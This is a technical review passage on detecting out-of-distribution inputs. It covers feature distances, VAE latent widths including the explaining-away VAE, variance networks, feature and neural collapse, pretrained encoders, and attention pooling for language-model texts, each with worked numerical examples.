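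In a wider comparison of 54 models, detection rose closely with ImageNet accuracy up to about 75%. Above that, the relationship was weaker and the choice of pretraining data mattered more. Some of the best scores arose because several of the strongest models had been pretrained on ImageNet-21K, the larger collection that supplies ImageNet-OOD's images. These models had already been trained on the supposedly new images, and their AUROC was much higher with hardly any change in accuracy. Such pretraining is useful in practice if it covers the inputs that turn up in use, but it makes the benchmark a poor test of how a model responds to something new.

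### Modelling the familiar data instead

A generative model learns the density of familiar inputs, *p*(*x*), without any class labels, so the complaint about classifiers doesn't apply to it. Li and colleagues object that detection depends on the ratio of *p*(*x*) to the density of foreign inputs, and the model learns only *p*(*x*). For example, suppose familiar inputs follow a bell curve centred at 0 and foreign ones a bell curve centred at 2, both with standard deviation 1. A model with the correct centre gives low density to inputs far from 0 on either side, and its AUROC is 0.855. If the model's centre is moved far to the left, it describes the familiar data very badly, but its density falls from left to right across the inputs. That is the ideal ranking in this example, so the AUROC rises to 0.921.

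They found the same tension in real models. The bell curves behind the Mahalanobis distance form a generative model of the features. As they gradually replaced the shared covariance matrix with a cruder one that treats all directions alike, the model described ImageNet's features less well but detected ImageNet-OOD better. Among generative models of faces, those that fitted the faces best were not the best at detecting CIFAR-10 images. A diffusion model trained on ImageNet did reasonably well on iNaturalist but failed badly on textures. It could often reconstruct textures accurately from noisy versions, despite never having trained on them.

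Density also depends on how finely a model divides its inputs into categories. Suppose that half the training pictures show dogs of 1,000 breeds and half show cats of 10 breeds, with all breeds equally common within each species. A model that learns the frequency of each breed assigns any particular dog a probability 100 times lower than any particular cat, although both are well represented in the training data. A model meant to detect other animals should ignore breed, but the density *p*(*x*) alone does not determine which details to ignore.

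The bell-curve example is less damaging than it looks, because it relies on knowing that foreign inputs lie to the right. If they are centred at −2 instead, the shifted model's AUROC falls to 0.079, while the correct model still scores 0.855. If foreign inputs are equally likely to come from either side, the ideal ratio rises steadily with distance from 0, so the correct model gives the best possible ranking. Density and distance are sensible guesses for someone who doesn't know where foreign inputs will lie, provided the features still contain what distinguishes those inputs from the training data.

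## What a learned width reports where there were no training data

Feature distance is defined relative to the training data, whereas a latent width is an output of the encoder that training optimises only for the training images. The VAE objective sums a reconstruction term and a KL term over those images, so its value is the same whether the encoder would give a new image a width of 0.1 or 10. The same weights produce every width, so the width for a new image depends on how the network extrapolates. The KL term pulls latent distributions towards the broad prior only at the training images, so it does not guarantee a large width elsewhere.

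Detlefsen, Jørgensen and Hauberg (2019), in *Reliable training and estimation of variance networks*, fitted one network to the mean and another to the variance of a noisy curve with a single input, using training inputs between 0 and 10. The predicted mean was almost perfect within that range but wrong outside it, where the predicted variance did not grow to reflect the error. Arvanitidis, Hansen and Hauberg (2017), in *Latent Space Oddity*, found a similar problem in a VAE's decoder, whose variance network gave high values in some empty regions of the latent space and low values in others. Both results concern the variance of a prediction, not latent width, but an encoder's width comes from the same kind of network.

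### The correct width may not grow either

An encoder that extrapolated perfectly could still fail, because the correct posterior may shift instead of widening, as in the earlier example where *x* was 3*z* plus noise. Catoni and colleagues derive this more generally for a linear decoder, which reconstructs an image as *x̂* = *Az*. Let *σ*<sub>obs</sub> be the assumed pixel noise and *v<sub>j</sub>* the squared length of column *j* of *A*, which measures how strongly the reconstruction responds to latent coordinate *j*. The part of the loss that depends on the width *σ<sub>j</sub>* is

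$$\frac{v_j}{2\sigma_{\text{obs}}^2}\,\sigma_j^2+\tfrac{1}{2}\big(\sigma_j^2-\ln\sigma_j^2\big)$$

The first term is the reconstruction error that comes from drawing *z* at random, and the second is the pull towards the prior. Their sum is smallest at

$$\sigma_j^2=\frac{1}{1+v_j/\sigma_{\text{obs}}^2}$$

With *v<sub>j</sub>* = 9 and *σ*<sub>obs</sub> = 1, the formula gives the width of 0.32 in that example. The image does not appear in the formula, so the correct width is the same for every image, however strange.

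Most decoders are nonlinear, so the formula holds only roughly, with *v<sub>j</sub>* measured at the point where the encoder places the image. The width there reflects how sensitive the decoder is to small changes in the latent, and depends little on whether the reconstruction resembles the image. If the encoder places a picture of a shirt among the handwritten digits, the shirt should get about the same width as a digit.

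This is close to what Catoni and colleagues observed. They trained a standard VAE with five latent coordinates on MNIST, then gave it images from other datasets and shuffled digits. In a shuffled digit, each pixel takes its value from the same position in some other digit, so every pixel keeps its usual range of values but the shapes disappear. The VAE reconstructed all of these inputs as digit-like images, and the widths did not rise.

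They also averaged all the digits into one blurred, unrecognisable image. Its width was 0.17, smaller than the widths of about half the real digits. The result was similar for the chest X-rays, where the width stayed almost constant under blur and heavy pixel noise.

They made the blended digits by decoding the average latent position of each class and mixing two of the resulting pictures. They then encoded the mixtures and fitted a parabola to the widths to locate each peak. The width peaked near the middle in only 14 of the 45 pairs.

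The width learned by a standard VAE does not reliably rise outside the training data. Engineers can address this by changing the model of how images arise, so that an image unlike the training data counts as weak evidence and the correct posterior widens. They can also add an explicit rule that makes the variance grow with distance from the training data.

### One latent variable that scales the whole image

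Catoni and colleagues change the model. Their explaining-away VAE (EA-VAE) has one extra latent variable, a positive number *s* that multiplies the decoder's entire output:

$$\hat{x}=s\,f(z)$$

The encoder estimates *s* along with the other latents. The name comes from the idea that a change in *s* can explain a change in the brightness range of the whole image, which a standard VAE has to explain by changing many latents together. For a fair comparison, one ordinary latent was removed from the model with *s*, so that both models had the same number of latents.

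With a linear decoder, the correct width becomes

$$\sigma_j^2=\frac{1}{1+s^2v_j/\sigma_{\text{obs}}^2}$$

If *s* is near zero, the output barely depends on *z*. Random draws of *z* then add almost nothing to the reconstruction error, so the pull towards the prior dominates and the width approaches 1. If *s* is large, small errors in *z* change the image a great deal, so the width has to be small.

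It remains to show that *s* shrinks for a foreign image. The images that a linear decoder can produce form a flat surface in the space of all images, and the reconstruction is the point on that surface nearest to the input. The model treats whatever lies off the surface as pixel noise. When *s* is large compared with the noise, Catoni and colleagues find that

$$s^2(D+\ln s)\;\propto\;\lVert x\rVert^2\cos^2(x,\hat{x})$$

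where *D* is the number of latent coordinates, ‖*x*‖ measures the image's contrast, and the cosine measures how well the reconstruction matches the image. The cosine is 1 for an image on the surface and 0 for one at right angles to it.

The formula balances two penalties. With a small *s*, the decoder can reproduce a strong pattern only if the latents lie far from zero, which the prior penalises. A larger *s* avoids this penalty but increases the penalty for random spread in *z*. If the decoder can reproduce only a faint part of the image, a large *s* brings little benefit, so *s* stays small.

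The table gives exact solutions for a simple linear model with five latent coordinates, *σ*<sub>obs</sub> = 0.5, a standard log-normal prior for *s*, and perpendicular decoder columns of length 1. If *s* were fixed at 1, as in a standard VAE, the width would be 0.45 in every row.

| Image | Contrast | Cosine | *s* | Width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 10 | 0.95 | 3.74 | 0.13 |
| Foreign | 10 | 0.20 | 0.78 | 0.54 |
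| Familiar but faint | 2.1 | 0.95 | 0.78 | 0.54 |
| Foreign, strong contrast | 47.5 | 0.20 | 3.74 | 0.13 |
| Blank | 0 | – | 0.29 | 0.87 |

At equal contrast, the foreign image has four times the width of the familiar one. But *s* depends on both contrast and match, so the width cannot distinguish a faint familiar image from the foreign one, or a foreign image with enough contrast from a familiar one. Catoni and colleagues guarded against this in their tests by rescaling the foreign images to match the pixel intensities of the training data. Anyone using the width to detect foreign images would need to do the same.

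The derivation gives the correct posterior for each image, but it does not show that the trained encoder will output that posterior for an image unlike its training data. The loss does not cover such images in an EA-VAE either. Experiments are needed to test whether the encoder extrapolates well.

### What the scale variable changed

In the MNIST model, the encoder did extrapolate well. The EA-VAE gave larger widths to shuffled digits and to images from other collections, whether its decoder was linear or curved. The average of all the digits now had a width of 0.36, and only about one real digit in 10,000 had a larger one. For chest X-rays, the width rose steadily as Catoni and colleagues added blur or noise. For blended digits, the width peaked at an intermediate blend in all but one of the 45 pairs.

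The change lengthened training on patches of natural images only slightly, from 62 hours to 67. With each of three distributions for *s*, the width approached that of the prior as the contrast of these patches fell.

Catoni and colleagues also tried two remedies that leave the decoder unchanged. A standard VAE estimates its reconstruction error from a single random draw of *z*, which might make the widths too small. They therefore trained importance-weighted autoencoders, which use several draws per image (5, 10 and 50 in their tests). The variance still did not rise at low contrast. The second remedy was Monte Carlo dropout, which runs the encoder repeatedly with random parts switched off. The total variance is the average variance across runs plus the variation between the runs' means. This method failed on the average digit, blended digits and foreign images.

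These failures support the claim that the fault lies in the model of how images arise. They do not rule out disagreement between models as a signal, because dropout produces only a limited range of models. Daxberger and Hernández-Lobato (2019), in *Bayesian Variational Autoencoders for Unsupervised Out-of-Distribution Detection*, look for disagreement in the decoder instead. They argue that many decoders fit the training data about equally well, and that a VAE with one fitted decoder ignores this uncertainty. Their method samples *M* decoders from an approximate posterior and computes

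$$D(x)=\frac{1}{\sum_m w_m^2},\qquad w_m=\frac{p(x\mid\theta_m)}{\sum_k p(x\mid\theta_k)}$$

where *θ<sub>m</sub>* stands for the weights of decoder *m*. If five decoders find an image equally probable, each *w<sub>m</sub>* is 0.2 and the score is 5. If one of them gives it a log-probability ten nats higher than the other four do, that decoder gets nearly all the weight and the score falls to 1.0, which marks the image as foreign. Daxberger and Hernández-Lobato report better detection than earlier methods on common benchmarks. In one version of the method all the decoders share a single ordinary encoder, so the signal comes from their disagreement and the latent width plays no special part.

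The evidence for the EA-VAE is also uneven. A model trained on ChestMNIST, a collection of small chest X-rays, gave larger widths to natural images, but on digits and clothes the EA-VAE did about as well as the standard VAE, and neither model's widths approached the prior. One would expect this if the scale variable corrects the posterior but does not control how it extrapolates beyond the training data. Catoni and colleagues suggest instead that models learn a richer set of features from some collections than from others. Either way, a user would have to test the width on the kinds of foreign image they need to detect.

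Most of these images were 32 by 32 pixels, although the main X-ray experiment used 224 by 224. The only test on varied colour photographs was preliminary. Catoni and colleagues converted ImageNet photographs into features with Inception-v3, a network already trained on ImageNet. They then trained ten VAEs and ten EA-VAEs on the features of one class, baseball players, and compared the widths for five other classes.

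The EA-VAEs separated desks, wall clocks and bookcases from the players more clearly than the standard VAEs did, but bridegrooms less clearly. The weaker separation of bridegrooms could be desirable, since they are people like the players, though both models gave scuba divers, who are also people, larger widths than any of the objects, probably because of the underwater colours. The comparison uses *t*-tests of the average widths, so, as with Wu and Goodman's brightness test, it tells us little about individual images.

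### Widths trained on ambiguous images

Probabilistic embeddings also give each image a distribution, but they learn its width from labels. The image that could show 17 or 47 comes from this line of work. Oh, Murphy and colleagues (2018), in *Modeling Uncertainty with Hedged Instance Embedding*, train a network to estimate whether two images show the same number. For two latent points, the probability of a match is

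$$p(\text{match}\mid z_1,z_2)=\frac{1}{1+e^{\,a\lVert z_1-z_2\rVert-b}}$$

where training sets *a* and *b*. The network averages this probability over random draws from the two images' distributions. The loss rewards a high probability for pairs that match and a low one for pairs that don't, with a small rate penalty.

Suppose that *a* = 2 and *b* = 4, that clear 17s lie at 0 and clear 47s at 8, and that a half-covered image is equally likely to be either. The training code pairs the covered image equally often with a clear 17 and a clear 47. If the network places it at 0, the average loss is 4.0 nats, because the network is confidently wrong in half of the cases. Placing it halfway, at 4, lowers the loss to 2.0. Placing half of its distribution at 0 and half at 8 lowers the loss to 0.69, the same as for a 50/50 answer. A broad distribution can therefore lower the loss when an image's label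 really is unpredictable.

Oh and colleagues covered 20% of the digits in their training images at random. In the test set, covered images generally had wider distributions than clear ones. With two-digit numbers and a two-dimensional latent space, representing images as bell curves instead of points also raised the accuracy of identifying covered images by their nearest neighbours from 58.3% to 76.0%. With more than three dimensions, all the methods were nearly perfect, so this advantage may matter mainly when the latent space has few dimensions.

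The training objective gives no reason to expect such a width to also indicate that an input is new. The network trained on many covered digits, so it can assign a wide distribution to another one without extrapolating. A sharp, uncovered letter of the alphabet would be new to the network, but no pair in the training data determines the width of its distribution. Oh and colleagues say that their method is designed to measure input (aleatoric) uncertainty.

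Scott, Ridgeway and Mozer (2019) offer some evidence in *Stochastic Prototype Embeddings* that a width can respond to unfamiliar kinds of damage. Their network classifies an image by its distance from each class's prototype, taking the latent variance into account. They trained it on coloured L-shapes in four classes that differed in colour, orientation or both. For a shape halfway between two classes, the variance was largest along the dimension on which those classes differed. They then tested two kinds of image that they describe as out-of-distribution. Adding random noise to the hue raised the variance for colour but not for orientation, while shortening the legs of the L raised both.

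This is better than a general alarm because it identifies which property has become hard to determine. But both changes are corruptions that remove evidence about classes the network already knows, and the experiment does not test a sharp image of a new shape. Scott and colleagues also use the method to classify handwritten characters that were absent from training, given one or a few examples of each. It represents each character by a prototype, which is an average of the examples that gives less weight to those with large variances. A clear example of a new character should therefore have a narrow distribution, and a width that grew with every new class would be a nuisance.

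Work on much larger networks also links the spread to ambiguity. *A Stochastic Latent Variable Generalization of Joint-Embedding Predictive Architectures* (Giakoumoglou, Giakoumoglou and Stathaki, 2026) trains a network to predict the features of hidden parts of a photograph from the visible parts. A random latent variable lets the network make different predictions for the same hidden part. Images reconstructed from these predictions differed about four times as much where the hidden content was ambiguous as where the surroundings determined it, as with sky or grass.

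Giakoumoglou and colleagues found that the variance of the predictions had a rank correlation of 0.33 with the actual error when they pooled patches from many images, but only 0.16 on average within an image. The variance can therefore help a little to identify difficult patches, but it does not reliably locate the errors. A high variance also would not show whether a patch was unfamiliar or just hard to predict.

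A width learned without foreign examples can still sometimes distinguish foreign images, as Wu and Goodman's learned variances did with house numbers. Their reverse test went less well, so an engineer cannot rely on the width to extrapolate correctly in a new application.

### Making the variance grow with distance

Arvanitidis and colleagues leave less to chance. They were studying distances in a VAE's latent space and wanted the decoder to have a high variance away from the training data, so that the shortest path between two points would avoid empty regions. They model the precision, which is 1 divided by the variance, with a radial basis function network:

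$$\frac{1}{\sigma^2(z)}=\sum_k w_k\,e^{-\lambda_k\lVert z-c_k\rVert^2}+\zeta$$

Each term is a bump around a centre *c<sub>k</sub>*, with a positive height *w<sub>k</sub>* and a reach set by *λ<sub>k</sub>*. Encoding the training images and grouping the resulting latents into clusters gives the centres. The reach of each bump depends on the spread of its cluster, multiplied by a constant the engineer chooses. Far from every centre, the bumps vanish and only the small constant *ζ* keeps the variance finite.

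For example, with centres at −2 and 2, *w* = 100, *λ* = 1 and *ζ* = 0.01, the decoder's standard deviation is 0.10 at either centre, 0.52 in the gap at 0, and 6.7 at 5. It approaches 10 farther out. The variance therefore rises between clusters as well as beyond them.

The resulting distances were more useful than straight-line distances. When Arvanitidis and colleagues used them to cluster the digits 0, 1 and 2 without labels, the F-measure, which scores how well the clusters match the true classes, rose from 77.6% to 94.3%. Random walks through the latent space also stayed near the training data, because the rising variance around it kept them from leaving. These results show that the variance describes the latent space sensibly, but neither experiment tested whether it can detect images from outside the training data.

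Detlefsen and colleagues build a similar rule into variance networks generally, and train it together with the rest of the network. They also point out that the estimated variance may be too low where training data are sparse. The variance that best fits a single observation is its squared distance from the predicted mean. A flexible network can bend its mean towards an isolated training point, which makes both this distance and the estimated variance small.

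Among their remedies are training on groups of neighbouring points and never adjusting the mean and the variance at the same time. For regions without data, they blend the network's estimate *σ<sub>θ</sub>*² with a fixed value *η*:

$$\hat{\sigma}^2(x)=\big(1-\nu(\delta)\big)\,\sigma_\theta^2(x)+\nu(\delta)\,\eta$$

Here *δ* is the distance to the nearest of a set of reference points that represent the training data, and *ν* rises from about 0 to 1 as *δ* grows. If the network's estimate is 0.04 and *η* is 1, the variance is about 0.04 next to a reference point, 0.52 where *ν* is 0.5, and close to 1 far away. The engineer chooses *η*, while training sets how quickly *ν* rises. But the training data can show only that the variance should be low near the reference points, and they contain little information about how fast it should grow beyond them.

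Of the six methods tested on the noisy-curve problem, including a Gaussian process and an ensemble, only the combined method tracked the changing noise, avoided underestimating it and gave a high variance outside the data. On four ordinary regression data sets, the largest gains came from neighbourhood sampling and a more cautious likelihood for scarce data. The extrapolation rule had less effect, which is unsurprising when the test points come from the same source as the training points.

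Detlefsen and colleagues then gave a VAE's decoder the new variance. For data shaped like the two moons, the variance was low along the crescents and high elsewhere, whereas a standard VAE's variance was arbitrary away from the data. The new model gave held-out images a higher probability than the standard VAE did on four image datasets, although the gain was slight for house numbers.

The repair leaves the encoder's width unchanged, and the repaired decoder variance can flag an unfamiliar image only if the encoder maps that image to an unfamiliar latent. A standard VAE trained on MNIST reconstructs images of shuffled pixels as digits, so it presumably places them near the latents of real digits, where the repaired variance is low.

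Applying the same rule to the encoder's width would require a measure of distance between images. Detlefsen and colleagues warn that straight-line distance often works poorly in high dimensions. An engineer could instead measure the distance between learned features, as Ju's Gaussian process layer does, but the width would then be another form of feature distance and just as vulnerable to feature collapse.

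## Whether the representation keeps what makes an input new

Feature collapse limits every score computed from the features, no matter which formula is used. How much a detector's performance suffers depends on how well the encoder preserves the property that makes an input new.

### An encoder that keeps one measurement of two

In the earlier example from van Amersfoort and colleagues, a classifier needs only the sign of one measurement, *x*<sub>1</sub>, and can ignore another, *x*<sub>2</sub>. Suppose that for familiar inputs the two are independent, both with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Foreign inputs have ordinary values of *x*<sub>1</sub>, but their *x*<sub>2</sub> has a mean of 6.

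The table gives the AUROC for four possible encoders. The first two scores measure distance from the centre of the training features. The last column gives the highest AUROC that any score could reach with those features, even if the engineer knew exactly where the foreign inputs lie.

| Encoder output | Straight-line distance | Mahalanobis distance | Best possible score |
|---|---|---|---|
| *x*<sub>1</sub> and *x*<sub>2</sub> | >0.999 | >0.999 | >0.999 |
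| *x*<sub>1</sub> and *x*<sub>2</sub>/100 | 0.50 | >0.999 | >0.999 |
| *x*<sub>1</sub> + *x*<sub>2</sub>/10, as one number | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.66 |
| *x*<sub>1</sub> only | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

When the encoder outputs only *x*<sub>1</sub>, familiar and foreign features have the same distribution, so even a detector trained on a million foreign examples would do no better than chance. If the encoder instead shrinks *x*<sub>2</sub> a hundredfold, the straight-line distance misses the difference, but the Mahalanobis distance, which accounts for the spread in each direction, recovers it. Mixing a little of *x*<sub>2</sub> into *x*<sub>1</sub> permanently removes most of the difference.

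For a real network, nobody knows the last column. The linear oracle of Li and colleagues was an attempt to estimate it.

### What the distance guarantee covers

The two-sided bound on the encoder was supposed to rule out the last row of the table. Smith, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Can convolutional ResNets approximately preserve input distances?*, prove that it cannot hold for the networks in use. No mapping from a space with more dimensions to one with fewer can satisfy the lower bound, and practical image classifiers almost always reduce the number of dimensions. (One of the paper's authors is van Amersfoort, whose own methods rely on the bound.)

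A CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 numbers. If the encoder outputs 640 numbers, then at any image there are at least 2,432 independent directions in which a tiny change leaves the features the same, to a first approximation. One can move away from the image in small steps along such directions, recomputing the directions after each step. For a walk of fixed length, the total change in the features is roughly proportional to the step size. With small enough steps, the walk can therefore end far from where it began with practically the same features.

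Engineers also typically set the spectral normalization limit between 3 and 6, well above what the proof for residual blocks allows, because this works better in practice.

Smith and colleagues look to spatial frequencies to explain why the constrained networks detect foreign images at all. Coarse shapes and gradual changes in brightness are low frequencies, and fine stripes and grain are high ones. A layer that halves an image's resolution keeps every second pixel in each direction. A row of pixels that alternates between 1 and −1 then becomes a row of 1s, the same as if every pixel had been 1. If the layer averages neighbouring pixels first, the row becomes all 0s, like a blank row. The stripes disappear either way, but a gradual change from left to right survives.

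Their second theorem concerns what survives. Let *H* be a filter that keeps only the low frequencies, and let *h*(*x*) = *x* + *g*(*x*) be a residual block whose correction *g* stretches distances by at most *α*, with *α* below 1. Then

$$\lVert H(h(x)) - H(h(x'))\rVert \;\ge\; (1-\alpha)\,\lVert H(x)-H(x')\rVert$$

provided that low frequencies dominate the difference between the two images. For a whole network, they must dominate at every layer that comes before a reduction in resolution. The theorem offers no protection to a difference that consists mainly of fine detail.

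Smith and colleagues checked the condition on real images. With the limit at 0.9, it held for 86% of the FashionMNIST inputs but only 18% of the outputs of the first block. Even so, the corrections shrank low-frequency distances in every case tested, which is enough for the bound. On CIFAR-10, they did so even without spectral normalization, so the constraint contributed little there. It mattered more on MNIST, where the first block of an unconstrained network passed the check only 60% of the time.

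Smith and colleagues easily produced collapse on purpose by searching for image changes that barely affect the features. The search moved CIFAR-10 images by 4.47 units, while the features moved by 0.89 with a limit of 0.9 and by 0.71 with a limit of 6. The features moved even less when the search used only low-frequency changes. Adding a smoothing filter after every block protected low frequencies from the search but greatly reduced accuracy. Because the search may produce images that no camera would take, it is better evidence about the guarantee than about ordinary use.

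The constraint did not improve detection in their own networks either. For CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100, the AUROC was 0.869 with a limit of 0.9 and 0.902 with no constraint. Against house numbers, it was 0.935 with the limit and 0.956 without it. The large gains that van Amersfoort and colleagues reported came from Gaussian-process methods whose training objective can reward collapse, and the constraint may matter most for such methods.

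### Noticing a change and predicting a mistake

An encoder can also keep differences that have little to do with whether the classifier is right. Postels, Segu and colleagues (2022), in *On the Practicality of Deterministic Epistemic Uncertainty*, tested this by making images gradually harder. They trained ResNet-50 networks on CIFAR-10 and applied 15 kinds of corruption, such as noise and motion blur, at five levels of severity. They also trained networks to label every pixel of street scenes from a driving simulator. They trained these networks on scenes with the sun overhead and tested them on scenes with increasingly heavy rain or with the sun progressively lower, until it was below the horizon.

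Calibration here means the AUROC for ranking wrong predictions as more uncertain than correct ones, not the usual agreement between stated probabilities and actual frequencies. The table shows this measure alongside ordinary OOD detection for networks trained on CIFAR-10. MIR and DCU fit bell curves to the features, as DDU does, but prevent collapse differently. MIR adds a decoder that reconstructs the input from the features, and DCU uses contrastive training.

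| Method | Detecting house numbers | Detecting CIFAR-100 | Mistakes on corrupted CIFAR-10 | Mistakes in the driving simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network, entropy | – | – | 0.782 | 0.854 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.885 | 0.820 | 0.866 | 0.843 |
| Ensemble | 0.937 | 0.758 | 0.850 | 0.863 |
| SNGP | 0.925 | 0.861 | 0.833 | 0.853 |
| DUQ | 0.843 | 0.766 | 0.773 | – |
| DDU | 0.663 | 0.638 | 0.673 | 0.467 |
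| MIR | 0.916 | 0.840 | 0.790 | 0.744 |
| DCU | 0.992 | 0.921 | 0.794 | – |

DCU detected foreign images far better than the other methods, but it predicted mistakes on corrupted images barely better than plain entropy. Contrastive training separates even images of the same class, which helps detect new images, but many of the differences it preserves do not affect the classification. Postels and colleagues explain the weakness of feature densities in general in much the same way. SNGP did better on corrupted images, and it is the only one of these feature-based methods that computes uncertainty from the predicted class probabilities.

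DDU's AUROC in the simulator was 0.467, so the pixels it rated as more familiar were slightly more likely to be wrong. Some of this poor performance may be due to how Postels and colleagues trained DDU. Its AUROC of 0.663 for house numbers is far below the 0.979 that Mukhoti and colleagues reported with a different network.

If these scores work because the encoder is constrained, a stronger constraint should improve them. Postels and colleagues varied the constraint's strength and tested the networks on handwritten digits rotated by up to 180 degrees. Only MIR clearly ranked mistakes better as the constraint grew stronger, with a rank correlation of 0.96. They found no such pattern for methods that try to preserve distances, and they suspect the cause is the use of straight-line distance between images.

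### Neural collapse and earlier layers

Engineers often keep training a classifier after it gets every training example right, because the loss can still fall. As they do, the features of each class tend to merge into a single point. The class centres move as far apart as possible, at equal distances and angles, and the classifier head ends up choosing the class with the nearest centre. Researchers call this neural collapse. It concerns training examples of the same class, whereas feature collapse can involve any two inputs, including ones from outside the training data.

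*Probabilistic Skip Connections for Deterministic Uncertainty Quantification in Deep Neural Networks* (Jimenez and Katzfuss, 2025) measures neural collapse by dividing the features' variance within classes by their total variance, and treats a layer as collapsed when this ratio is below 0.2. In the earlier example, with healthy lungs around −5 and diseased lungs around +5, the variance is 1 within each class and 26 in total, so the ratio is about 0.04. The representation has collapsed by this rule, but an input at 0 is still clearly distinct from both classes.

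Tight classes can therefore make a foreign input easier to detect. But whatever pulls all the images of diseased lungs to one point may pull a foreign image there too. This cannot be detected from the ratio, which depends only on familiar data.

Jimenez and Katzfuss use the ratio to find earlier layers that have not collapsed, then pick the one where assigning each input to the nearest class centre is most accurate. They reduce that layer's output to fewer dimensions and fit a Gaussian to each class. This method, the probabilistic skip connection, requires no retraining of the network. In a ResNet-50 trained on CIFAR-10, spectral normalization delayed collapse until the final layer. Without it, some earlier layers had not collapsed but still classified the images about as accurately as the final layer.

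An earlier layer in a chain contains at least as much information about the input as any later layer, because the network computes the later ones from it. It also contains more irrelevant detail, which a Mahalanobis distance includes, so choosing a layer is a compromise between keeping information and excluding irrelevant detail.

Jimenez and Katzfuss tested this with the images of digits and clothes that Mukhoti and colleagues had used. In VGG-16, an older network without residual connections, the skip connection raised the AUROC from 0.93 to 1.00. In ResNet-18, the AUROC was 0.99 with the skip connection, spectral normalization or neither. Clothes look so unlike digits that these results tell us little about subtler differences. On CIFAR-10, replacing the original classifier with one that uses the earlier layer reduced accuracy only from 96.0% to 95.8%.

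Another option is to drop the distance constraint and change the features that training produces. *Discriminant Distance-Aware Representation on Deterministic Uncertainty Quantification Methods* (Zhang, Das and Kumar, 2024) compares each feature list with 64 or 256 learned reference directions and passes the similarities to a DUQ-style classifier. Extra loss terms push the directions apart and discourage the network from relying on only one of them.

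On the two moons, an ordinary network squeezed both classes and the foreign points onto a single line, with foreign points on top of familiar ones. The new features kept them apart. On CIFAR-10 against house numbers, the AUROC was 0.949, compared with 0.940 for SNGP and 0.947 for an ensemble of ten. The gain is small, and the accompanying proof establishes only an upper bound on how far the mapping can stretch distances, which does not rule out collapse. (In the same comparison, DDU scored 0.936, which supports the suspicion that the 0.663 from Postels and colleagues depends on their setup.)

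### What large pretrained encoders change

An encoder trained on many kinds of images is more likely to keep differences that a particular classifier doesn't need. *A Geometry-Based View of Mahalanobis OOD Detection* (Janiak, Binkowski and Kajdanowicz, 2026) compares large vision encoders, with ImageNet as the familiar data. The table gives the Mahalanobis distance's FPR95 for four families of encoder, averaged over five collections of unfamiliar images. CLIP encoders, for example, were first trained to match images with captions. All the encoders received final training on ImageNet, some after extra training on a larger labelled collection.

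| Encoder family | ImageNet only at the end | Larger collection, then ImageNet | Same, with a larger network |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT | 45.7% | 35.7% | 25.3% |
| DeiT3 | 43.3% | 37.6% | 36.6% |
| CLIP | 40.2% | 33.5% | 29.7% |
| EVA02 | 37.6% | 40.8% | – |

The extra training helped three families and made EVA02 slightly worse. Part of the benefit may come from encoders having already seen some of the supposedly new classes, as Li and colleagues found for ImageNet-OOD. Janiak and colleagues also found that classification accuracy was a poor predictor of detection performance. Some models were more than ten percentage points more accurate than others but no better at detection.

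Two properties of the familiar features were more informative. The local intrinsic dimensionality estimates how many directions the data vary in around a typical point. The spectral slope describes how quickly the variance within classes falls from the widest direction to the narrowest. Across the models, detection tended to be better when the product of the dimensionality and the slope's steepness was lower. This correlation comes from a limited set of encoders, but an engineer can compute the product without any foreign images.

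In a vision transformer pretrained on ImageNet-21K, some of the evidence of novelty lay in directions where familiar images hardly vary, and the Mahalanobis distance worked best when it relied mostly on those directions. As with the encoder that kept *x*<sub>2</sub>/100, the difference between new and familiar inputs is small next to the main variation but large relative to how much familiar inputs vary in that direction. Deleting the narrowest directions to save memory could therefore remove evidence that an input is new.

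Janiak and colleagues then divided each feature list *z* by a power of its length, ‖*z*‖<sup>*β*</sup>. Setting *β* = 0 leaves the features unchanged, and *β* = 1 gives the unit-length features of Müller and Hein. With *β* = 0.5, a list of length 9 shrinks to length 3. The best *β* varied widely between models and was sometimes negative. Choosing *β* from the two geometric properties gave an average FPR95 of 35.3% over 12 encoders, compared with 37.2% for unchanged features and 36.0% for unit-length features.

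### Language models: averages that hide and scores that run backward

A language model produces a separate list of features for each token, which is a word or part of a word. A detector often averages these lists into one, which can lose a difference that the encoder kept. *AP-OOD* (Hofmann, Huber and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with texts of two tokens. Every familiar text has one token near (1, 1) and one near (−1, −1), while every foreign text has tokens near (−1, 1) and (1, −1). Both kinds of text average to about (0, 0), so a detector that receives only the average cannot tell them apart.

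Their remedy is attention pooling, a weighted average whose weights depend on the tokens themselves. For token features *z<sub>s</sub>* and a learned direction *w*, the pooled features are

$$\bar z = \sum_s a_s z_s,\qquad a_s = \frac{e^{\beta w^\top z_s}}{\sum_t e^{\beta w^\top z_t}}$$

where *β* now sets how strongly the weights favour tokens that point along *w*. Take *w* = (1, 1) and *β* = 1. In a familiar text, the token at (1, 1) gets 98% of the weight, and the pooled features have a value of 1.93 along *w*. In a foreign text, both tokens get half the weight and the value is 0. The full method learns many such directions from familiar texts and measures how far each pooled value lies from the corresponding value for the training data. With *β* = 0 and as many directions as features, it reduces to the usual Mahalanobis distance on averages.

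Hofmann and colleagues tested the method on a model that writes one-sentence summaries of BBC news articles. The texts from outside the training data came from other news sources, Reddit and chat dialogues. On average, the method misclassified 4.67% of them as familiar, compared with 39.69% for the Mahalanobis distance on averaged features and 27.84% for the next-best method. The improvement over the Mahalanobis distance was greatest for news from CNN and the Daily Mail, where that method had done worst and the rate fell from 92% to 13%. For English-to-French translation, however, the rate only fell from 77.08% to 70.37%, so averaging is unlikely to be the main obstacle there.

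Even when the features contain the difference, a distance can rank the inputs the wrong way round. *Useful Features, Backward Scores* (Saghir, 2026) used nine numbers to summarise how a text's internal representation changes from one layer of a language model to the next. The reference data were ordinary texts, and the texts to detect were hateful or toxic. These were outside the reference data, but the language model may well have been trained on similar texts.

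On held-out texts from a hate-speech collection, a linear classifier trained with labels separated hateful texts from ordinary ones with an AUROC of 0.644. The Mahalanobis distance computed from the same nine numbers scored 0.444, below the chance level of 0.5, so the hateful texts tended to look more typical than the ordinary ones. Saghir found similar reversals on another collection of online comments (0.467) and on ironic tweets (0.435).

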